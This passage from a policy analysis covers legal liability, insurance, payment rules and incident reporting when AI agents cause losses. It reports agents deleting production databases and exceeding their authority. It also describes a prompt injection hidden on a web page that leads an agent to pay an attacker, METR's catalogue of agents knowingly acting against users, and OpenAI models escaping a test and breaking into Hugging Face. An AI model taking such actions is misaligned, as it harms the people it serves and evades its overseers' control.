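Courts make exceptions, as in a 1979 Californian case about a builder who took too long to renovate an airport restaurant. The court let the restaurant's operator, who had no contract with the builder, sue for lost profits because the work was specifically meant to benefit that restaurant and the loss was easy to foresee. The rental firms could use this argument against PocketOS, though they already have a contract with it. The argument is much weaker against Railway, which hosts databases for many kinds of businesses. Another exception is negligent misrepresentation, the basis of Jake Moffatt's claim against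 Air Canada, but it doesn't fit a deletion, which misleads nobody.

The firms could also argue that data is property, so deleting it counts as damage. American courts have disagreed with each other on this. Even if the argument succeeded, the company that owned the data would benefit most, but the liability caps in its contracts with Anysphere and Railway also apply to negligence claims.

American product liability law lets people sue the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness, but it mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, so a business that has lost only data and sales would find it harder to use. The law is also unsettled on when software counts as a product. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, says plaintiffs are likely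 to claim that agents were badly designed or lacked safeguards and warnings. It adds that Florida's attorney general has already used this theory against OpenAI.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would have ruled out the argument that the tribunal took Air Canada to be making. The plaintiff must still show that the law recognises the claim, so the economic loss rule is unaffected. A defendant may also dispute what caused the loss, or argue that the loss was unforeseeable or somebody else's fault. An agent vendor could therefore still say, as Amazon did about Kiro, that the user had given the agent too much access.

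### Europe's new rules cover family photos but not booking records

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude or cap this liability.

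That would change the result for some victims. Suppose someone in Lyon asks an agent to tidy a home computer and the agent deletes ten years of family photos. The directive covers the destruction of data, so the owner could claim for any financial loss, such as the cost of a recovery service. If a free backup exists, there may be nothing to claim.

PocketOS would get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner uses the same data privately. It therefore wouldn't cover William Baude's lecture notes, which Claude deleted while renumbering pages, because he needed them for his job. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. Individuals can't claim for pure economic loss either.

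A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped businesses more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. National law would still have decided which losses counted, and in some countries these include a business's lost income. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in PocketOS's position therefore depends on its contracts and national law, and has to find its own evidence.

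### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

An agent in the legal sense, such as an estate agent who negotiates for a seller, owes the client loyalty and care, and can be sued for failing to provide them. Software can't owe duties or pay damages. Stern and Greenwood point out in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that it therefore can't be held liable or make agreements for itself. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

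Courts can still use ideas from agency law to decide whether an act counts as the deployer's. They can do so in three main ways:

- **Authority.** The deployer permitted the act, expressly or by implication, or led an outsider to believe that it had. An office manager who tells an agent to buy chairs for under $5,000 has authorised an order for $4,000.
- **Ratification.** The deployer learns what happened and accepts it. If the agent spends $7,000 and the manager, knowing this, keeps the chairs, the manager has approved the purchase after the fact.
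- **Negligence.** The deployer was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. The fault here is the deployer's own, so nobody has to decide what the agent was allowed to do.

Ratification requires knowledge of the important facts. A Robinhood customer who gets a notice of an unwanted trade and waits to see whether the price rises may well have ratified the trade. Nik Pash didn't ratify Lobstar Wilde's gift merely by finding out about it, but the lack of ratification gave him no way to get the tokens back.

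The comparison with employees does not hold for accidents. An employer usually has to pay when an employee carelessly harms somebody at work, even if the employer hired and trained that employee carefully. Software is not an employee, so a victim may have to prove that the deployer itself was careless. A deployer that tested its agent, restricted its access and kept backups could then owe nothing for a freak mistake, even though it would have had to pay if a clerk had made the same one. Courts may extend the employer's rule to agents. There is a good case for doing so, because otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software.

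Stern and Greenwood suggest that a customer could argue that a provider running an AI shopping agent on their behalf is itself their legal agent. The provider would then owe the customer a fiduciary duty, which means it would have to put the customer's interests ahead of its own. A provider that steered purchases towards shops that paid it commission would face serious legal risk. Some providers may accept this duty to win customers' trust, but others will try to exclude it in their terms. In its enterprise contract, Railway already denies any agency relationship or fiduciary duty between itself and the customer.

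A US court has let job applicants go ahead with a related claim of discrimination against Workday, which makes software that screens applicants. According to PYMNTS, the court accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used the software. The ruling shows that a vendor can be directly liable to people who never bought its product. It doesn't establish that a vendor is liable for a deleted database, because it relies on discrimination law, which specifically covers employers' agents.

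### Payments by the user's own agent

Banks often have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise. This helps with payments made by the customer's own agent only if they can count as unauthorised.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E protect American consumers who use debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. But a consumer who gives another person their card or login is responsible for that person's transfers, even ones that go beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or colleague who exceeds their authority.

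An AI agent isn't a person, so this exception may not strictly apply, but the bank can then argue that the agent is only a tool and that the consumer started the transfer. Someone who asks an agent for a $100 hotel room and gets one for $1,000 will probably lose a dispute with the bank either way, and would have to rely on the hotel to cancel the booking.

Credit cards offer somewhat more protection. A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but that limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had even apparent authority to do so. A shop that receives the right card details from the customer's account has little reason to doubt that authority. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that didn't arrive or weren't what they agreed to buy, but this doesn't help if an agent bought the right item and paid too much for it.

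Prompt injection is harder to classify. If a thief steals the consumer's login and sends money, the transfer is unauthorised. If the thief tricks the consumer into sending it, banks generally treat the transfer as authorised. An attack that hides an instruction to the agent on a web page falls between these cases, because the attacker never holds the login and the consumer never decides to pay. The consumer has the better argument, because the attacker chose both the payee and the amount. But the bank can object that the consumer connected the agent, and there is no settled rule on this point.

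In the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. For most online payments, it must also make the payer confirm their identity in two ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and tie the payer's approval to a specific amount and payee. A payer who approves a €1,000 hotel booking on their phone has consented, even if the agent chose badly. If the agent completes the payment with stored credentials, the payer can deny having consented. The bank may reply that handing those credentials to an agent was gross negligence, which can leave the payer with the whole loss.

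These protections are mainly for consumers. An American business is usually bound by a transfer that passed a reasonable security procedure it had agreed with its bank, and European banks can agree with larger businesses to waive many of the refund rules. Crypto users have even less protection. In a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Coinbase User Agreement*, Coinbase warns that accidental transfers may be unrecoverable and that it can't cancel a transfer after submitting it to a blockchain.

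### What insurers cover

A standard American business liability policy pays when the policyholder injures someone or damages their property. Insurers excluded electronic data from the usual definition of property long before AI agents existed, so such a policy probably would not have covered the deletion of PocketOS's data. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest of them excludes even injury and physical damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. This exclusion matters more here because the rental firms' claims against PocketOS would be for professional mistakes.

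Cyber insurance is the closest fit for a deleted database. Many policies pay to restore data and replace income lost during an outage, though often only after a waiting period of several hours. Some cover only losses from an attack or a security failure. The agent at PocketOS used a valid token for a command that Railway allowed, so an insurer could deny that security had failed. A policy that also covers accidental system failures or staff mistakes would be more useful. Before connecting an agent to production, a company would do well to ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers the agent's mistakes.

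New insurers have started to sell the missing cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for losses from AI products that perform worse than expected. Such a policy depends on a measured standard, such as the share of correct answers a chatbot gave when the insurer tested it. If that share later falls from 95% to 85%, the policyholder can show that the chatbot got worse. It is harder to cover a single disastrous deletion this way if the agent's overall performance hasn't changed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with an audit of their safeguards.

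Some wallet providers have also begun to include cover. MetaMask's wallet for agents, launched in June 2026, covers specified kinds of loss up to $10,000 per event, according to Monexus News' *MetaMask puts a security floor under AI-agent wallets* (2026). Consensys, which owns MetaMask, disclaims losses from the "unintended autonomous behavior" of an agent that the user authorised, so users need to check whether an agent's own mistake is covered. Even if it were, $10,000 would replace only a quarter of the $40,000 that the recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens got for them.

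To set a premium, insurers need to know how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are, but the incident catalogues contain neither figure. An insurer that can't estimate a risk will either exclude it or charge heavily for it. Exclusions are therefore weak evidence that agents are unusually dangerous, but they leave deployers without cover.

### The case for leaving the loss with the deployer

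Some lawyers and vendors would consider most of these results fair, because the deployer chooses the agent, decides what it can reach and knows what is at stake. Anysphere can't tell whether a $200 subscription is being used on a hobby project or a database worth millions. If it had to pay for every deletion, it would have to charge all its customers for the risks taken by the least careful. It is cheaper for the company with the valuable database to restrict the agent, keep a backup and buy insurance. Vercel says it can't establish after an unexpected bill what the user knew about the agent's actions, so it holds users responsible for what agents do with the access they were granted.

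This argument is persuasive in cases like Alexey Grigorev's. He understood Terraform, switched off the permission requests and could easily have tested his backups, so he didn't need a new law. The argument also counts against making the model developer pay for every loss, since Anthropic had no say in where PocketOS kept its tokens.

The argument assumes that deployers can get the limits and insurance they need. PocketOS couldn't get a Railway token limited to domains, and Jason Lemkin couldn't separate his test and live databases on Replit. Only the suppliers could offer these safeguards. Under contracts like those in the table, a supplier that doesn't offer them risks perhaps a few thousand dollars per customer. Bad publicity gave Railway and Replit a much stronger reason to act, but a supplier faces such publicity only when a victim has an audience.

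This argument is hardest to apply to the rental firms. They didn't choose Cursor, Claude or Railway, and may not have known that PocketOS used an agent. They could have bought insurance against a booking outage, but they couldn't limit what the agent could do. Their best claim is against PocketOS, a small company that may have capped its own liability and couldn't pass much of the loss on to its suppliers.

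A narrower reform would leave the deployer responsible in most cases, but stop suppliers from relying on a liability cap when they failed to provide a cheap, standard safeguard that the customer couldn't add itself, such as a 48-hour delay on deleting a production database. Courts could move some way towards this through the existing exception for gross negligence, as such safeguards become normal and leaving them out becomes harder to excuse. Frankfurt Kurnit, in the analysis that PYMNTS summarises, similarly warns that what passes for reasonable care today may look negligent once the industry has settled its standards.

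## Supervision, incident reporting and the record of what happened

Anyone who claims compensation for an agent's mistake has to show what the agent did. Financial firms have long had to test and monitor their trading algorithms and keep records for regulators. By contrast, a company whose coding agent deletes its customers' bookings usually doesn't have to tell any authority. Several companies may also each hold part of the record needed to explain the deletion.

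### EU rules on algorithmic trading

Under *Algorithmic trading*, Article 17 of the EU investment law MiFID II, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its regulator. The regulator can then ask how the systems work, what limits they have and how the firm tested them. The European Commission added detailed rules, known as RTS 6, which open with a chapter on *General organisational requirements* (2016). They require a firm to:

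- test each algorithm outside production, to check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, and have a designated person authorise its release;
- block orders whose price, value or volume is out of range, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until an employee switches it back on;
- monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds;
- be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, and know which algorithm, trader or client each one came from;
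- record every material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it.

Firms that trade at high frequency must also keep details of every order for five years. British banks have similar duties under the *Algorithmic Trading* part of the PRA Rulebook.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes the power to cancel all orders as a way to withdraw outstanding orders, so it can't undo completed trades. Cancelling orders would have done little about the shares Knight Capital had already bought, and the firm would also have needed a plan for shutting the router down.

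ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says firms must apply their limits to a customer's original order as well as to the smaller orders they split it into, which addresses another gap in Knight's controls. Knight's 4 million trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a size limit on individual orders might have let them all through.

The briefing, published in February, is non-binding (ESMA, 2026), but it answers several questions about AI agents. The rules still apply when a person approves each order, if an algorithm chose the price, timing or size. They don't cover an agent that only suggests investments. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains "fully and solely responsible" for compliance, and its traders must not be able to override the hard limits themselves.

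Testing requirements are the hardest for a language model to meet. ESMA expects algorithms to be testable and explainable, which is hard to reconcile with an agent's unpredictability. It also treats retraining a model or replacing an outside provider as a reason to consider retesting. A bank that rents a model would therefore need to know whenever the developer changed it. The practical solution is probably to stay on one version of the model, give the agent a short list of permitted actions and keep the limits in separate software.

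### What regulators have said about agents

American regulators have mostly pointed to the rules they already have. FINRA, which oversees brokers, made agents a new focus of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its guidance for firms that use generative AI includes logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was used and when, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert warns that agents may exceed the authority users meant to give them and that the agents' reasoning can be hard to trace. Ruppert includes agents that execute trades among the types firms are beginning to explore, but adds that these observations create no new requirements.

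The House Democrats who wrote to the SEC about agents at retail brokers also raised the accountability of AI developers (Law360, *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has talked more openly about new rules. In March 2026 it set up a task force that covers autonomous systems, among other subjects (Orrick, 2026, *CFTC chair announces formation of Innovation Task Force*). The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said in May that exchanges and other regulated firms might face rules on AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). By October he was promising a "grounded" approach in a speech and asking the industry for its views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

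Rules on fraud and market manipulation pose a separate problem because they often require intent. The SEC could penalise Knight for poor controls without showing that anyone had meant to trade. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph Hall asks what could replace intent if an agent commits a financial crime with no person behind it.

The Bank of England has been more willing than other regulators to admit a gap in its rules. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of everything they do was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

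Breeden's main worry about trading is that many agents could react to the same event in the same way and make a market fall faster. The Bank is running simulations to find out which features of an agent cause this, and Breeden raised the possibility of switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market. Such a switch wouldn't help one customer whose agent had sold at the wrong moment. For now, Breeden said, trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

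Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms that deal with consumers, published *The Mills Review* in July. The review suggests that full autonomy is unlikely to fit the current rules, and recommends giving the FCA its own AI tools to spot risks that spread between firms. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, within three to six months the FCA is to review which activities it regulates, but it will keep its existing rules on senior managers' responsibility and the treatment of consumers.

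### Private traders and crypto wallets

The EU's trading rules impose duties on investment firms, not on private customers. If a firm gives a customer direct electronic access, meaning the customer's orders go to the exchange under the firm's trading code, ESMA holds the firm solely responsible for compliance. Most people who trade through an app don't have this access.

ESMA also counts a firm as trading by algorithm if it executes orders that another market participant's algorithm produced. If this covers orders from a private customer's agent, a European broker that accepts them would have to comply with RTS 6. The briefing gives an example with two firms and doesn't say whether private customers are covered. Either way, ESMA expects brokers to have some check against mistaken orders. Like the American market access rule, such a check catches an order at an absurd price but not a poor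 trading decision.

The EU's trading rules cover even less of crypto, because they apply to financial instruments and most crypto tokens don't qualify. Under MiCA, a separate EU law, companies that hold crypto for customers need a licence, but those that only supply wallet software the customer controls don't. In the United States, CFTC Chairman Michael Selig told staff to give guidance on when developers of such software must register, according to Willkie's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

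A supervisor's authority therefore depends largely on who controls the keys. Public statements about Bankr's wallets conflict on that, so a supervisor would have to establish who controls them before deciding whether it had any authority over the company. Nik Pash controlled Lobstar Wilde's wallet himself, so he would have had no licensed firm to complain about.

### When is an agent's mistake a reportable incident?

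The EU and the United States have no general duty to report that an agent deleted a database or agreed to the wrong price. The EU's AI Act comes closest, with a duty to report "serious incidents". An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
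- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

PocketOS's weekend without its data could qualify only under the last of these, and the argument would be weak because Railway recovered the data. Even Knight's $460 million trading loss isn't obviously harm to property.

The duty also applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not writing code or shopping, and ESMA confirms that the list currently excludes algorithmic trading. The European Commission reviews the list every year. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

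Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty could apply to the developer of the model inside a coding agent, but it uses the same definition of a serious incident, and the developer has to find out about the incident first. If a customer deletes a database with Cursor and complains only to Railway, Anthropic may never hear of it.

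California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to model developers, but only those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Knight's loss was less than half that amount, and none of the agent cases comes near it. Because SB 53 is meant to catch disasters, it will produce almost no information about ordinary losses.

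### A bank, a small software firm and a private trader

Under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, a European bank must report a major incident whether or not an AI agent caused it. If an agent deletes a payments database, and this takes payments offline for three hours and costs the bank €150,000, the incident is major because it affects a critical service, lasts more than two hours and costs more than €100,000. The bank must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. A later report must give the root cause.

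The current Article 17, as given in Better Regulation's *Algorithmic trading*, also applies DORA's standards to trading systems. An American bank must tell its main federal regulator within 36 hours about a failure that seriously disrupts its services, whether or not an attack caused it. Neither duty would apply if the bank's agent made a foolish trade that passed every limit, because no system would have failed.

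Whether a small software firm must report lost data depends mostly on whether the data was about people. If PocketOS were European and its booking records included drivers' names and addresses, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would treat their accidental loss as a breach even if nobody stole them. PocketOS would have to tell the rental firms without undue delay. The rental firms would then have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put the drivers' rights at risk. If the agent had deleted only prices and vehicle mileages, the GDPR would not require either notification.

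American states have breach laws too, but these generally apply when an outsider gets hold of personal information. They usually don't cover a deletion that exposes nothing, so PocketOS probably had to tell only those customers whose contracts required it. Likewise, if a shop's agent sells a $400 chair for $4, neither the shop nor the buyer has to report the mistake.

A private trader has no duty to report a loss, test an agent or keep any records. The trader's broker must check and record each order, but that record starts when the order arrives. The broker could use it to prove, for example, that the agent sold 200 shares at 10:14. The trader's instruction to "keep my losses small this week" may exist only in a chat history that the trader is free to delete.

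### The records a finding of fault would need

Several of the disputes in the earlier cases could have ended quickly if someone had published the right file.

| Record | What it could settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a later test uses the same model | Agent vendor and model developer |
| Standing instructions | Whether the agent broke a rule | Agent vendor for its own text, deployer for project files |
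| Earlier conversation, including any summaries of it | What the agent had been told and what it had lost, as with Lobstar Wilde | Deployer or agent vendor |
| Tool outputs, in order | What the agent saw before it acted, such as Replit's empty query results | Deployer or agent vendor |
| Approval settings and answers | Whether a person agreed, which is disputed for Amazon's Kiro | Deployer or agent vendor |
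| Log of commands received | Which command ran, when, and with which credential | Infrastructure provider |

A deployer such as Alexey Grigorev, whose agent ran on his own computer, can already have most of these records. The model developer may keep its copy of the exchange for only a few weeks, or keep no copy if the customer chose that for privacy. The rental firms that used PocketOS had none of these records, and had no contract with three of the four companies that might have them.

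Even a capable victim of a break-in by an AI agent can lack part of the record. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, discovered that an AI agent had entered its systems, and OpenAI then confirmed that its own models had escaped from an isolated test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). But Hugging Face hadn't set the test, and IST still listed the wording of the prompts in this and similar incidents as an open question. Without the prompts, outsiders can't judge how far the models departed from their instructions.

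A group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records. Private victims have weaker ways to obtain and preserve evidence. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company that expects to be sued must keep them. A victim should therefore write to every company involved within days, before routine deletion removes the logs. For a loss the size of Jake Moffatt's $812, a dispute over documents would cost more than the claim is worth, and small-claims procedures often allow very few demands for documents.

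Individuals in Europe have two other ways to get evidence. Under the GDPR, they can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which should include their conversation with its chatbot. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has a plausible case. Neither law helps a business that has lost its own data. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to produce logs, and companies to keep them for at least six months, but it gives victims no general right to see them.

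Agents don't seem to be erasing this evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or removed traces from the logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught them all. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because 18 of the incidents came from METR's own tests and 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, where somebody was already keeping logs. An agent that had wiped its record would be less likely to appear in the collection, and METR can't rule out worse cases that companies missed or didn't disclose.

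Accidents are a more likely threat to the evidence. If an agent can delete a production database, it may also be able to delete logs stored beside it. Keeping a copy of the logs somewhere the agent can't write to would solve this cheaply. The copy will contain passwords and customers' data, though, so the company has to secure it and decide how long it can justify keeping it.

### Mandatory reporting

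The simplest proposal is to require companies to report losses caused by agents. IST points out that recent disclosures by AI companies and testers varied widely in detail, and asks what a standard form should look like. The table above would be a reasonable start, with the size of each loss and who bore it, details that the incident catalogues mostly lack.

The burden of reporting depends on which incidents companies must report. If every deleted file counts, a ten-person company will spend its time filling in forms, and the regulator will receive thousands of reports about work that somebody restored in a minute. A threshold that covers only disasters, as in SB 53, produces almost no reports to learn from. Companies would also object that a frank report gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them. That fear might lead them to describe an agent's mistake as a misconfigured access control,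 which is how Amazon described its own outage.

Aviation addresses this with a confidential system, run by NASA, to which pilots and others report voluntarily. Its reports are good for finding causes but, as Kumar and colleagues note, they can't be used to measure how often things go wrong. Even if reports were mandatory, a regulator would need to know how many sessions agents had run to calculate a rate, and only the agent vendors and model developers could supply that number.

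A sensible first step would be to require a report when an agent causes a permanent or costly loss to someone who didn't deploy it. Jason Lemkin and Grigorev could then choose whether to report what happened to them. PocketOS would have had to report the rental firms' losses that Saturday if they were costly enough.

### Identifiers for agents

A second proposal would give each agent a separate identity, so that its actions are logged separately from a person's. Trading firms in the EU already do something similar, because RTS 6 requires them to know the algorithm and client behind each order. At Amazon, a separate identity for Kiro would have shown whether the agent or the engineer sent the command that took down Cost Explorer.

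Inside a company, an administrator can do this easily by creating an account for the agent instead of lending it an employee's, and can then also give it fewer permissions. The serious objections are to public identifiers, which an agent would have to show to every website it visits. Amazon could use them to bill its advertisers correctly, but also to shut out rival shopping agents or show them worse prices. Public identifiers would also let companies track what people delegate to agents. Dishonest operators would not use them, and most owners of x402 wallets already don't register their agents.

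Regulators could therefore require internal identifiers for agents that handle other people's money or data. They could leave public identifiers to be settled together with the question in Amazon v Perplexity of whether a shop may refuse an agent at all. Neither kind of identifier shows why an agent acted as it did.

### Independent investigation

After the Hugging Face break-in, advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. According to IST, OpenAI engaged the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour, but METR has said that its review is brief, answers specific questions and isn't a full search for the root cause. A company that picks its own reviewer can also limit what the reviewer examines.

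An investigator with legal powers could collect the files from all the companies at once, as the SEC collected Knight's emails and code. In the PocketOS case, those files would have been Cursor's approval settings, Anthropic's record of the session and Railway's explanation for the two-day recovery. The findings would help other companies even if nobody sued.

Such investigations are slow and need scarce experts, so an agency could take on only a few each year. Companies would worry about trade secrets and about findings being used in court, though a law could keep some of the material confidential. The agency would also have to move fast, because developers retire old models, and once the version involved is gone, nobody can rerun it in the same situation to see how often it makes the same choice. A legal duty to preserve the logs and keep the model available to investigators would cost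 less than a full inquiry and be worth having even where no inquiry follows.

### Approval for acts that can't be undone

The last proposal would require a person to approve any irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending crypto. Breeden's doubt is about human approval of all of an agent's actions, so limiting the rule to irreversible ones would partly address it. Approval was also the most effective safeguard in Wang and colleagues' tests, though one model left most of its tasks unfinished when approval was required.

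People approve things they shouldn't, as Grigorev did, and they check less carefully as the requests pile up. Suppose an agent makes 300 crypto transfers a day and each takes a minute to check. Checking them all would take five hours, and nobody would do it properly for long. If a reviewer only had to check transfers over $500, and there were ten of those a day, it would take ten minutes.

The other 290 could still add up to $145,000, so the rule would also need a limit on the daily total. It would also need to stop an agent from splitting one large transfer into many small ones. ESMA warns that blocked trades can be split in the same way.

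A delay like Railway's usually protects data better than an approval step, because it also works when the approver misunderstands the request. A blockchain transfer has no such delay once the network has confirmed it, so the wallet provider would have to hold large payments before sending them. Some traders would refuse to use such a wallet, because prices can change a lot while a payment waits.
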